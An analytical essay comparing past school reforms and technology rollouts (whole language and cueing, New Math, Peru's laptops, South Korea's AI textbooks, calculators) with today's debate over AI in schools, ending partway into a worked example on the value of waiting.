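Controlled studies give better evidence than California's scores. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, set up at the request of Congress, published *Phonics Instruction*, which combined 38 studies. These contained 66 comparisons between systematic phonics, taught in a planned sequence, and lessons with unsystematic phonics or none.

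Pupils taught systematic phonics finished 0.44 SD ahead on average. The advantage was about 0.55 SD for children who started in kindergarten or first grade and 0.27 SD for those who started later. It held against every alternative the panel examined, including whole language, and was the same size in randomised and non-randomised studies.

About three-quarters of these results concern reading or spelling single words, which phonics lessons practise. The panel found that younger children also gained in comprehension, but it found no reliable gain for pupils above first grade in general. Most of the studies tested children at the end of the lessons or of the first school year, so they could not show whether the advantage lasted. Later reanalysis of the panel's data put the benefit closer to a quarter of a standard deviation, which is still large for a school reform.

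The panel also warned against overcorrecting. It wrote that phonics is "never a total reading program" and should not dominate lessons in time or importance.

### Cueing and the laws against it

Whole language lost official favour in the 1990s, but teachers kept using a technique associated with it. In "three-cueing", a teacher encourages a beginner stuck on a word to work it out from the picture, the sentence and perhaps the first letter. A child who sees "rabbit" under a drawing may say "bunny" and move on without reading the word. Researchers object that this draws attention away from the letters, when children need practice in matching letters to sounds to fix words in memory.

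In 2019, almost 20 years after the panel's report, three-quarters of American teachers in kindergarten to 2nd grade said they used cueing, according to *More States Are Taking Aim at a Controversial Early Reading Method* (Schwartz, 2025). Reading Recovery, the tutoring programme with disputed long-term results, is also based on cueing.

Legislators in at least 15 states then banned cueing from parts of their education systems over three years, according to Peak's *New reading laws sweep the nation following Sold a Story* (2025). Many were responding to the podcast *Sold a Story*, which had attacked the method. In July 2026, a memo on the Alabama State Department of Education's *Prohibition of Three-Cueing in K-12 Public Schools and Educational Preparation Programs* (2026) told school districts to check all their materials for cueing. Oklahoma's new law prohibits training teachers in it, according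 to the Bush Institute's *Monthly Education Update* (2026).

Some of these laws go further than the research. Missouri's law allows cueing only as a supplement and calls for phonics to make up most of the instruction, according to KBIA's *Missouri lawmakers ban controversial reading instruction model as primary method* (2025). The National Reading Panel had advised against spending most of the instruction time on phonics. The panel also did not test cueing by itself, and one of the approaches it describes as phonics teaches children to combine letter sounds with clues from context.

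Esther Quintero of the Albert Shanker Institute, a think-tank affiliated with a teachers' union, agrees that no good evidence supports cueing, but doubts that banning it is the best way to change what teachers do. She told Schwartz that a ban might backfire. Supporters of bans answer that more than 30 states had already told schools to use evidence-based methods, often without defining them, and that cueing continued.

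### England's phonics programme

England changed its reading lessons in the opposite direction and learned much more from the change. In the mid-2000s a government review led by Jim Rose, a former schools inspector, recommended synthetic phonics, in which children learn the sounds of letters separately and then blend them into words. The evidence was promising but thin. Teacher magazine's *Teaching reading with synthetic phonics* mentions positive results from a small study in Scotland. England had also begun a pilot in 172 schools and nurseries, but the government adopted the method before it could know how the pilot's pupils would read at 11.

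The programme then spread in stages. Each local authority that joined received money for a literacy consultant, who worked intensively with about ten schools a year and offered courses to the rest. The last authorities joined in 2009–10. *Changing how literacy is taught* (Machin, McNally and Viarengo, 2018) uses this timetable as a natural experiment, because for several years some schools had received the training and similar schools had not.

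Machin and colleagues compared the pilot schools and the first wave with schools chosen for the same help when their authorities joined later. A school picked for help in 2009 probably resembles one picked in 2006 more than it resembles the average school. They used national records to follow more than 270,000 pupils through tests at ages 5, 7 and 11.

The gains were large at ages 5 and 7 but had vanished on average by 11 (McNally 2016, *Children's reading*), probably because most children eventually learn to read under any method. Children from poor families and those who did not speak English as a first language were still ahead at 11, and McNally judges that their gains alone justified the cost of the training.

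Schools were not randomly assigned to the programme, and the study measures the combined effect of phonics and a year of coaching for teachers. It still provides far more evidence about England's reform than California ever had about either of its reforms. Neither government waited for full evidence, so the difference came mainly from the order in which schools joined.

### The New Math

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US government paid mathematicians and teachers to rewrite school mathematics. They wanted children to understand its structure instead of memorising procedures, so even young pupils were taught sets and number bases other than ten. The largest group, the School Mathematics Study Group, tried out draft textbooks in classrooms and revised them. The textbooks were tested more than the whole language method of teaching reading was, but the trials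 could not show how pupils would do over several years.

Commercial publishers copied the approach, and within a few years it had reached elementary schools across the country. In 1962 the Study Group began a five-year study of more than 100,000 pupils. Pupils broadly learned what their textbooks stressed. Those with the new books tended to do better on understanding, and those with traditional books on calculation.

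Those findings came out as the public was losing patience with the reform. Parents could not help with the homework, and many elementary teachers had little training in the ideas they had to teach. The mathematician Morris Kline attacked it in *Why Johnny Can't Add* in 1973, and by the mid-1970s schools were going "back to basics".

Critics revived the argument in California in the 1990s, when they condemned the state's 1992 mathematics framework as "neo-new mathematics". The state put calculation back into maths books through the same laws that restored phonics to reading books.

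### Open-plan classrooms

Open education came to the United States from English primary schools in the late 1960s. Visitors admired classrooms where children moved between activities at their own pace, and American districts began building schools with few interior walls so that teachers could work together and regroup pupils. The districts relied on visitors' reports and educational theory, and no trial had shown that children learned more in such buildings.

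Noise was the obvious problem. Teachers put up bookcases and partitions, and many districts eventually built walls. Open-plan schools had gone out of fashion by the late 1970s, but the buildings remained, so children went on attending them while their teachers taught in a conventional way. Smarick thinks his own school was built in 1976, near the end of the trend.

The research on open education is less negative than its reputation. In 1982 Rose Giaconia and Larry Hedges combined the results of about 150 studies and found that it made little difference to test scores on average, though some programmes improved creativity and attitudes to school. Most of this research concerns the teaching style, which some schools used in ordinary rooms, so it is only indirect evidence about classrooms without walls. Districts seem to have spent heavily on a change that did little to help or harm learning.

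### Checklists for judging websites

When pupils started using the web for schoolwork, librarians and teachers gave them checklists for judging websites. A popular one, the CRAAP test, covered currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Reich, who began teaching web searching to history pupils in 2003, told his classes to look for citations and an "about" page, to avoid Wikipedia, and to trust .org and .edu addresses over .com ones. He recalls that the advice "seemed reasonable and evidence-informed at the time".

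Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University did not publish a careful comparison until 2019. They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where a respectable logo or domain name misled them. The fact-checkers soon left the page and searched for what other sources said about the organisation behind it. This habit, which the researchers called lateral reading, led them to better answers in less time.

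The comparison was small, and it showed how experts work, not that a lesson can teach pupils to do the same. But it undermined the checklists' main assumption, that a careful reader can judge a site from the site alone. Reich called the result "a gut punch", because teachers had spent nearly two decades giving millions of pupils poor advice. No authority had ordered schools to use the checklists, so none could withdraw them, and there is no specific date when their use ended.

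| Change | Promise | Evidence at adoption | Spread | Later findings | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language and cueing | Understanding and enjoyment of books | Theory; some contrary advice | Statewide in California from 1987; most US teachers of young children used cueing in 2019 | Systematic phonics works better, especially for beginners | Eight years for California's policy; states still banning cueing in 2026 |
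| New Math | Understanding in place of memorised procedures | Classroom try-outs of draft textbooks | National within a few years | Better understanding, weaker calculation | About 15 years |
| Open-plan classrooms | Freedom to move, regroup and teach in teams | Visitors' reports from England | Many new schools of the late 1960s and 1970s | Little average effect of open education on test scores | About ten years for the fashion; longer for the buildings |
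| Website checklists | Ability to spot unreliable sites | Librarians' expertise | Millions of pupils | Fact-checkers do better by leaving the site | No clear end |
| Synthetic phonics in England | Better early reading | A small Scottish study and a review | National by 2009–10, in stages | Early gains for all; lasting gains for pupils at risk | None |

### Why teaching methods outlast the evidence

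Cueing survived for decades after researchers turned against it, partly because schools had already bought reading series that used it, and replacing a series is expensive. Publishers also have good reason to revise a popular product instead of dropping it. When states began to demand evidence-based lessons, some companies added "a bit of phonics" and kept the cueing, according to Kymyona Burk of ExcelinEd, an advocacy group that drafts model bans. Mark Seidenberg, a cognitive scientist, told Wisconsin legislators that publishers include every kind of strategy to avoid offending anyone. He also thinks that none of the alternatives is "really great", so a district that wants to switch may have few good options.

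The effects of teacher training last even longer than textbooks. By 1995 California had eight years' worth of new teachers who had known only the progressive approach, and many educators thought these teachers would need retraining. The state did not require trainee teachers to show that they understood evidence-based reading instruction until 2025, under a law passed in 2021. RaShaun Kemp, a Georgia state senator who introduced a ban on cueing, told Schwartz that many teachers do not realise they are using it. Teachers who are unaware of this are unlikely to look up the research on cueing.

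Educators also hold on to their beliefs about teaching despite bad results. At a conference in November 1995, months after California's worst results, the education professor Jerome Harste vowed that critics were not "scaring me into going back into direct teaching". Kenneth Goodman, another leading advocate, dismissed the test scores as political fodder. In 2023, more than half of Connecticut's school superintendents asked for exemptions from a reading law, and several testified that their existing programmes worked for most pupils.

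They may have been right about most pupils. If the average child learns to read by 11 whatever the method, as McNally suggests, a teacher who uses a poor method will still see most pupils learn to read every year. The teacher can easily attribute the difficulties of the minority it fails to their homes or abilities. Everyday experience is therefore a weak check on a teaching method, even for a conscientious teacher.

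The New Math lacked some of this protection. Parents noticed quickly when children could not do sums, and many elementary teachers had never believed in the reform or fully understood it. That may be why it faded within about 15 years.

### How well Smarick's history holds up

Smarick is right that schools adopted whole language and open classrooms on enthusiasm, but he is too generous to them on timing. The National Reading Panel reported 13 years after California's framework, and the Stanford study came 16 years after Reich began teaching with checklists. Cueing continued even after there was good evidence against it.

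The English results support his belief that whole language hurt poorer children most, because poorer pupils there kept their gains from phonics. His claim that it harmed "millions" is harder to establish, because nobody knows how many teachers gave up phonics, and the English results suggest that most children catch up. His remark that educational revolutions never succeed is too sweeping, since England's did, and a list of fads leaves out the changes that worked.

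The history gives less support to Smarick's remedy, a two-year pause for school boards to deliberate. A pause beginning in 1987 would have ended before researchers had conducted most of the studies that the National Reading Panel later reviewed. Deliberation also did not prevent a reversal in California, where a large committee, about half of them teachers, drafted the 1992 mathematics framework and the state was retreating from it within four years. Observers told Carlos and Kirst that the committee's most influential members all thought alike, and that dissenters may have kept quiet under peer pressure.

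England's experience suggests a different safeguard, introducing a change in stages and measuring the results. This would have exposed some children to an unproven method, but far fewer than California did.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

California's officials chose the whole-language method of teaching reading, and children encountered it only because schools taught it. Few would have encountered it if the state had refused to approve it. Pupils bring chatbots into their schoolwork themselves, so refusing to adopt AI prevents much less exposure than refusing whole language would have. Officials also cannot end pupils' own use by changing a textbook list or retraining teachers.

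The comparison works much better for AI that a school system chooses. A district that put the same AI reading tutor into every first-grade class next September would repeat what California did in 1987, leaving no classes without the change for comparison. The reading wars also suggest that such a tutor could stay in use despite bad results if teachers had built their lessons around it and most of their pupils were learning to read anyway.

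Educators' beliefs can draw schools towards AI as well as keep old methods going. In *AI Has a Place in Education, Just Not in My Classroom*, the seventh-grade literacy teacher Court Shuller describes a graduate-school professor who was sceptical of reading science and kept rejecting proposals for research on explicit vocabulary teaching. The professor urged Shuller to look at the latest educational technology instead, and Shuller eventually added an AI component. This is one teacher's account, but it shows an untested tool being included for reasons that had little to do with evidence.

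The website checklists are the closest parallel, because pupils were already using the web when schools began to teach them about it. Schools now have to do the same with AI, and supporters of bans often recommend lessons about the technology as the safe alternative to using it. Reich thinks current advice on AI literacy has about as much evidence behind it as the CRAAP test had when it was new. In its compulsory high school AI modules, New York could spend years teaching teenagers something that later research contradicts.

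## School technology adopted before it was tested

School systems have bought laptops, tablets and software with as little evidence as California had for whole language. Peru gave out some 900,000 laptops, Los Angeles set out to buy an iPad for every pupil, and South Korea put AI textbooks into classrooms without a pilot. These purchases wasted a lot of money, and people who want schools to wait on AI can fairly cite them. It is much less clear that they harmed children's learning. Researchers ran a large randomised trial only in Peru, where test scores barely changed. In Korea, most pupils never opened the AI textbooks.

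### One Laptop per Child in Peru

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab announced the One Laptop per Child programme in 2005. Its XO was a cheap, durable laptop for children in poor countries. The team promoted it as a "$100 laptop", but governments paid about $200. Peru, the largest customer, bought 902,000 laptops, which implies a cost of about $180 million for the machines alone. Each came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books but no internet access.

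Peru decided by lot which of 956 small rural primary schools would get laptops, a step most buyers of school technology have not taken. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017) used 318 of these schools for a first evaluation. After 15 months, schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the others, but their pupils did no better in maths or language. There was weaker evidence of a gain in general cognitive skills.

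Because fifteen months may be too short a test, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, followed another 531 schools from the same lottery for ten years. They found no significant effect on schools' academic performance, or on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school or went to university. An earlier draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), puts the largest plausible gain on second-grade tests at 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading.

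The laptops may have done harm, since the share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was one percentage point lower in schools that had them. The draft also reported that fewer pupils finished primary school on time, but that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The control schools later received some laptops too, about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which would shrink any difference between the groups. But the findings were the same for the early years, when the gap in access was widest.

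The laptops had little effect because schools made little use of them. In a 2013 survey of 140 schools, teachers in the programme were much more likely than other teachers to have had training, but their digital skills were no better and they used computers in class only slightly more. Pupils' skill with the XO laptop improved by 0.40 standard deviations, but their scores on tests of reasoning and vocabulary did not improve. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), by the same researchers, concludes that the main difficulty is often effective use, not access.

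Another technology, internet access, did seem to help Peruvian schools. In a study by Lakdawala and colleagues, cited in the 2024 draft, second graders' scores were 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher one year after their schools gained access and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five years. The connections were not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than that from the laptop trial, but it suggests that one year may be too soon to write off a technology.

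### Los Angeles's iPads and its chatbot

In 2013 the Los Angeles school board approved the first stage of a plan to give an iPad to each of the district's roughly 650,000 pupils. Officials expected the whole project, including better wireless networks, to cost at least $1 billion, much of it from bonds that voters had approved for school buildings. The tablets came with a digital curriculum from the publisher Pearson that was still unfinished when the district bought it.

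Within weeks, about 300 high-school pupils found they could get round the web filter by deleting a profile from the tablet, and the district took many of the devices back. Evaluators from the American Institutes for Research later visited 245 classrooms and saw only one teacher using the Pearson curriculum. In August 2014 the superintendent, John Deasy, suspended the contract after journalists published emails showing that he and his staff had been in contact with Apple and Pearson before the bidding opened. He resigned that October. The district recovered about $6.4 million in a settlement the following year. It never compared pupils who had iPads with similar pupils who did not, so the tablets' effect on learning is unknown.

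Ten years later the district tried again with a chatbot called Ed. Its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, introduced Ed in March 2024 as a personal assistant that would tell pupils and parents about grades, attendance and assignments, and direct them to learning materials. The district had agreed to pay a start-up called AllHere up to $6 million, and had paid about half by June, when the company put most of its staff on leave. The district then switched the chatbot off. In November, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors.

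Ed was far cheaper than the iPads and failed for a different reason, the collapse of its supplier. But in both cases the district announced a product for everyone before seeing whether a few schools could use it. Los Angeles has since become much more restrictive about school technology. Michigan Public's *Sweden set to ban mobile phones in schools* (2026) lists the screen rules the district adopted before its AI block: no screens until second grade, daily caps after that, a ban on YouTube, and an audit of every education-technology contract.

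### South Korea's AI textbooks

The Korean case is the closest to what a school system might do with AI today. In January 2023 the education ministry announced that schools would start using AI digital textbooks in 2025. The software was supposed to analyse each pupil's level and pace, adjust the lessons, and pass the data to the teacher. The ministry planned to start with maths, English and computing and to cover most subjects by 2028.

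State auditors later examined how the ministry had reached this decision. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports that officials made it in seven internal meetings, without running a pilot or asking pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the books. Publishers began work in August 2023 but did not get the technical standards until December, so some had to redesign their systems. Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme, told parliament that a printed textbook takes 18 months to develop and nine to review, whereas the AI books had 12 months for development and three for review.

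The ministry had planned to make the books compulsory, but in January 2025, under pressure from parliament and teachers, it let schools choose whether to use them for the first year. That March, 37% of schools adopted them. The auditors found that even in these schools, only 8.1% of pupils used the books on more than ten days between March and May, and 60% never logged in. Of 513 maths and English teachers surveyed in those schools, 85.5% had never used the books or had stopped. The most common reason they gave was that the books were just the paper textbook on a screen.

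Some teachers liked the AI textbooks. Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) describes a survey by the publishers and their trade association in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the books found them useful. The publishers had an obvious interest in that result, and most teachers who found the books useless had stopped using them, so the figure excludes them. Kim Cha-myung, an elementary-school teacher, told Rest of World that the books saved him time and helped weaker pupils. He also thought the programme had failed because the government rushed it.

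On 4 August 2025 South Korea's National Assembly stripped the AI textbooks of their legal status as textbooks, making them supplementary material that schools can choose whether to use (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*). By the next semester the adoption rate had halved to 19%, or 2,095 schools. Politics strongly influenced the timing. Yoon Suk Yeol, the president who had championed the books, lost office in April after trying to impose martial law, and his successor, Lee Jae Myung, had campaigned on dropping the policy. Lawmakers acted after a single semester, too early to know whether the books affected learning.

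Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal* reports that auditors put public spending from 2023 to 2025 at 1.41 trillion won, roughly $900 million, and that the publishers estimate they invested a further 800 billion won. Most of this was the cost of adopting the AI textbooks, not of dropping them. Some of the public money went on equipment and teacher training that schools can still use. Dropping the books also spared local education offices a subscription bill that the auditors expected to reach 1.07 trillion won in 2028 alone.

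Litigation and industry costs from the reversal are still growing. In June 2026 more than ten publishers sued the ministry for about 200 billion won in damages. A ruling on their separate constitutional complaint is at least two years away. The government has won early rulings in related cases. In July a Seoul court dismissed a suit over the switch to voluntary adoption (Edaily, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하* ["Suit to cancel optional AIDT adoption dismissed at first instance"], 2026). In August it dismissed another over the fees the ministry had set (Park Min-kyung, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하* ["Court dismisses Chunjae suit over AI textbook fee notice"], 2026).

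Publishers have meanwhile cut developers and research. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* ("Government calls for AI education but neglects edtech"), found that Visang and i-Scream Media had reduced research spending this year by 37% and 66% respectively, although their sales and profits had risen. A bill to support the industry has stalled. Kim told Rest of World, "We no longer trust the government." If Korea later wants a better AI textbook, it may have fewer companies able or willing to make one.

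### Sweden's return to books

Sweden quickly expanded the use of digital devices in schools from around 2010, according to The Daily Star's *Swedish schools turn back to paper amid worries over digital impact*. The country changed course in 2023, after its reading and maths scores fell in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. A review by neuroscientists and paediatric experts had advised the government that heavy device use could impair concentration and that print might be better for learning.

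The most visible cost of the change is textbooks. The Swedish Government's *Government investing in more reading time and less screen time* (2024) lists grants for books and teachers' guides of 685 million kronor in 2023 and 658 million in 2024, with 755 million proposed for 2025 and 555 million a year after that. The total through 2026 is about 2.65 billion kronor, or about $280 million. The government also proposed 433 million kronor a year for school libraries. Schools that had never owned a tablet would still need books, so not all of this spending is the cost of undoing a mistake.

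Sweden has not banned computers from its schools. Preschools no longer have to use digital tools, and children under two may use only books and other non-digital materials. National tests in the third year of school have stayed on paper. A ban on mobile phones was due to begin this autumn, and a new curriculum that gives priority to books should follow in 2028. But a high school in Malmö that the Associated Press visited in May still gives every pupil a laptop, though it discourages using it in class unless the teacher asks.

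Opponents of the policy include the Swedish Edtech Industry, a trade association, which says that 90% of future jobs will require digital skills. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that seven-year-olds need to start learning them. A 17-year-old at the Malmö school thought schools didn't need to teach these skills, because everyone uses devices in their free time.

In the next PISA results, published in September 2026, Sweden's reading score fell by 21 points to 466, while the OECD average fell by 14 to 463, according to Persson (2026) in *Bottennotering för Sverige i senaste Pisamätningen* ("Record low for Sweden in latest PISA survey"). Sweden had been above the average in 2022, but its school agency now describes the country as level with the average, in a passage quoted by Enfeldt (2026) in *Pengarna eller Pisa?* ("The money or PISA?"). In *Försämrade Pisa-resultat visar att regeringens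 skolsatsningar är nödvändiga* (2026) ("Worse PISA results show that the government's school investments are necessary"), Regeringskansliet, unlike the government's critics, presents the fall as proof that the government's reforms are needed.

The 2025 scores can't show whether Sweden's return to books worked, because the pupils tested were about 13 when the book grants began and had learned to read under the old policy. The scores also don't show that devices caused the decline. Denmark's reading score fell by 29 points and Norway's by 24, and every Nordic country recorded its lowest results so far, but scores also fell across the OECD. Sweden had no comparison group when it introduced devices or when it brought back books, much as California had none when it adopted whole language and then phonics.

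### Pocket calculators

Calculators became cheap enough for pupils in the 1970s, and many parents and teachers feared that children who used them would never learn arithmetic. People now have the same worry about cognitive offloading to chatbots. Unlike most worries about school technology, the one about calculators led to a lot of research fairly quickly.

In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled the results of 79 research reports in a meta-analysis. Pupils who used calculators alongside traditional maths lessons generally got better at paper-and-pencil work, both in routine exercises and in solving problems. They also had a better attitude to maths and more confidence in their ability. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the average pupil's basic skills.

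Later reviews had broadly similar findings. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both the teaching and the tests. Results were mixed when pupils took the tests without calculators, but she found no overall harm. In 2018 Jeremy Hodgen and colleagues reviewed the research for the Education Endowment Foundation and reached a similar conclusion. They advised against daily use in primary school and favoured freer access in secondary school.

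These findings depend on how calculators were used and on the pupils' age. The 1986 result is about calculators added to ordinary instruction, so pupils were still learning to calculate by hand. Many fourth graders, who are 9 or 10, are still practising long multiplication and division, and a calculator does the work they are supposed to be learning to do. A 15-year-old working out the area of a garden has usually mastered the multiplication and can spend the time on the geometry.

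It also helps that a calculator does only part of most problems, because the pupil still has to read the question, choose the operation and notice when the answer is absurd. Schools could protect practice in arithmetic by deciding which exercises and exams allowed calculators. England's GCSE maths exam still includes a paper that doesn't allow them.

| Case | Scale | Cost | Evaluation | Outcome |
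|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Laptop per Child, Peru | 902,000 laptops | About $180 million for the machines | Randomised, up to ten years | No significant effect on test scores or completion |
| iPads, Los Angeles | Planned for about 650,000 pupils | At least $1 billion planned | Classroom visits, no comparison of learning | Contract suspended after a year |
| Ed, Los Angeles | Intended for the whole district | About $3 million paid | None of its effect on learning | Switched off after three months |
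| AI textbooks, South Korea | 37% of schools, then 19% | 1.41 trillion won public, 800 billion won private | Audit of use, none of learning | Lost textbook status after one semester |
| Return to books, Sweden | Nationwide | About 2.65 billion kronor in book grants, 2023–26 | No comparison group | Too early to judge |
| Pocket calculators | Most school systems | Low, and often paid by families | Dozens of studies, pooled in several reviews | No general harm; gains alongside ordinary teaching |

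### How representative the failures are

Calculators are the exception in this table partly because nobody describes their adoption as a scandal. Journalists and auditors investigate billion-dollar purchases that go wrong but rarely return to ones that work, and people soon stop thinking of a successful tool, such as the photocopier, as technology. Reich's history of hasty adopters is stronger evidence than a list of scandals because he has looked for successes among them, but it also depends on which cases researchers and reporters have written up.

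Some of the bias favours the technology, because companies publicise their successful schools and keep quiet about the ones that cancelled. A pilot that raised scores in one enthusiastic school may appear in a sales brochure while ten others that had no effect go unreported.

A fairer sample would include every programme tested, whatever the result. The British and American programmes that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis examined come close to that, and their average effect was 0.06 SD. Most were not technologies. All had looked promising enough for someone to fund a trial, so an ordinary purchase might do worse. Oreopoulos and Low report slightly better results for maths practice software. The Peruvian researchers also note more positive results for particular learning platforms than for laptops alone, especially where pupils used the platforms after school and so got extra teaching time.

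Compared with this sample, the famous failures look less unusual than their reputation suggests. Peru's laptops did worse than the average programme by perhaps a twentieth of a standard deviation. They were a failure because of how much they cost and how much had been promised. The sample gives little support either to people who expect AI to transform schools or to those who expect it to ruin them, because most things that schools try change test scores very little in either direction.

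### Why the devices did so little

However, AI isn't necessarily harmless just because laptops were. A product that is rarely used can waste money but can't do much to a child's mind. Peru's teachers hardly used the laptops in class, Los Angeles's teachers ignored the Pearson lessons, and most Korean pupils never opened the AI textbooks.

Curriculum changes can have substantial effects. A teacher who adopts a reading method, for example, uses it every day with every child. Phonics lessons helped beginning readers, while Tennessee's full-day pre-kindergarten may have done lasting harm to the children who attended. A change that takes up more hours can help or hurt more, so curricula are a better guide than laptops to what heavily used AI might do.

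As with laptops, pupils have so far made little use of the AI products that schools supply, such as Khanmigo and the app in Estonia's AI Leap. But they took up general-purpose chatbots without waiting for a school to buy them. The history of unused devices is therefore a decent guide to how much pupils will use AI tutors that districts buy, but a poor one to how much they will use the chatbots on their phones.

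### Software that can do the assignment

A more basic objection to all these comparisons is that no earlier device could do what AI does. *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for AI language lessons on cheap home computers, treats this difference as a reason for optimism. It attributes the results of the Peruvian trial to the limits of the software, not to the laptop. In 2012 nothing that ran on the laptop could read any text aloud, listen to a child or correct a sentence, and now such software exists.

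This argument has some merit. Korea's teachers complained mainly that their textbooks were paper books on a screen, and that complaint would not apply to a tutor that could hold a conversation. But better software removes only one obstacle. Khanmigo can discuss a pupil's mistake at length, yet most pupils ignored it. The Peruvian researchers, who also see possible uses for AI, stress how little anyone knows about fitting technology into ordinary lessons.

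The same difference can be a reason for alarm, because a chatbot can write a pupil's essay and an XO laptop could not. The earlier devices did not carry the risk that pupils would lose practice at writing, so the mild results of their failures cannot rule out that harm.

Calculators can do a few school assignments from start to finish, such as a page of long divisions. Hembree and Dessart found harm in fourth grade, where that kind of practice matters a lot. AI extends the problem from arithmetic to nearly every subject, and it also takes over the steps that calculators left to the pupil. It can read a word problem from a photograph, choose the method and write out the working. Teachers who ask pupils to show their working to check whether they understand now learn much less from it.

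The conditions under which calculators helped still seem to apply. They fit the Turkish trial, where only the chatbot that gave whole answers did harm, and the successful lessons in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, which teachers directed. But it is harder to separate the pupil's work from the tool's with a chatbot. Teachers can see a calculator on a desk and usually know which step it does, whereas how much of the work a chatbot does depends on what the pupil types, often at home.

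### Low benefit or expected harm

The historical record gives school systems reason to expect little benefit from the AI products they buy. A district that puts an AI tutor in every classroom next year should expect about the usual 0.06 SD, or nothing if teachers don't use it. This strengthens the case for waiting, because it makes it more plausible that pupils lose little during a pause. But this holds only on average, and the Peruvian internet results suggest that some benefits take years to appear.

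The record does not support expecting such products to make children learn less. In the device cases, the clear losses were money, staff time and trust. Evidence that AI damages learning has to come from studies of AI itself, and the studies that have found harm concern older pupils. For six-year-olds, the nearest historical parallel is probably the fourth graders who used calculators, which is a reason for care but fairly little evidence on which to base a national policy.

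Governments can avoid repeating South Korea's mistake with AI textbooks without banning AI tools. The auditors found from just three months of login records that hardly anyone was using the books. A one-term trial in a few dozen schools would have shown the ministry the same thing before it asked publishers to build textbooks for the whole country. The auditors have since asked the ministry to pilot any new kind of textbook before introducing it.

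## What can be undone: the costs of reversing adoption and of reversing a ban

South Korea's lawmakers stripped AI textbooks of their official status in a single vote, but the publishers' lawsuits over the change could last for years. The exit cost of a decision is the money, time and learning lost in undoing it. People who want schools to wait tend to assume that AI has a high exit cost and a ban has a low one, so a school system that waits can always change its mind. That assumption is reasonable for a national textbook programme but doubtful for some other uses of AI and for some bans.

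### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a general problem with controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 governments could still have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but so much else depends on cars that they are very hard to change.

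Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they would discover a mistake quickly and could fix it before it did much damage. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight his related advice to keep several options open and avoid relying on any one technology. A district following this advice might license two AI tutors for a year in a few schools instead of rebuilding its maths course around one company's product.

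Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people who know nothing about a technology's effects can't tell how much flexibility to pay for. But he thinks such ignorance is rare. The electric car was new in 1990, yet its effects were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. He applies the argument to the computer tutors of the 1990s and concludes that schools should develop them slowly and monitor them from the start, rather than avoid them. He also thinks software that helps teachers decide is easier to correct than software that decides for them, because teachers adapt quickly when something goes wrong.

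AI in schools is more like the electric car, since researchers had studied calculators and tutoring software for decades before ChatGPT. It is also at both stages of Collingridge's dilemma, because most districts have bought few AI products for pupils and could still drop them cheaply, while pupils' own use of chatbots is much further along. The interviewer on the Defense of Freedom Institute's *Freedom to Learn* podcast said that 86% of American school pupils used AI in 2024–25. A ban can therefore still stop AI products from becoming entrenched in lessons, but it probably comes too late to stop pupils from forming the habit of using chatbots.

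### The value of waiting

Economists have worked out when it is better to postpone a decision that is hard to undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve or develop land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem through a plan for a ring road that threatened public forests around Paris. Because a cleared forest can't be recovered, waiting lets planners learn more about what it is worth while they can still choose either option.

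A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces uncertain future benefits with their average and picks the option with the higher total. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this method leads to irreversible choices too often, because it leaves out the chance to decide later with better information. Their result holds even for people who don't mind taking risks.

The value of waiting is the gain from postponing a choice that is hard to undo until more is known. Economists call it quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for what the information is worth to someone who has waited. In simplified notation, it is

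*E*[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(*E*[*A*], *E*[*B*])

*A* and *B* are the later payoffs of the two choices, and *E* is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the expected payoff of choosing after the truth is known, and the second is the expected payoff of choosing before. The difference can't be negative, but it is zero if nobody learns anything in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, also concludes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

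These models treat development as completely irreversible, but few school decisions are. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) covers the more realistic case of a buyer who can return an unfamiliar product for a fee. With a higher fee, the buyer investigates more before making a first choice and is more likely to choose the familiar product.

### A worked example

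Suppose a school system is deciding whether to give an AI tool to its next five cohorts. The tool either raises every cohort's score by 10 points, with probability 0.6, or lowers it by 10 points, with probability 0.4. A cohort without the tool scores 0. Everyone learns which is true after one cohort, whether or not this system has adopted the tool. These numbers are illustrative.

If the system can drop the tool for free, the two options compare as follows:

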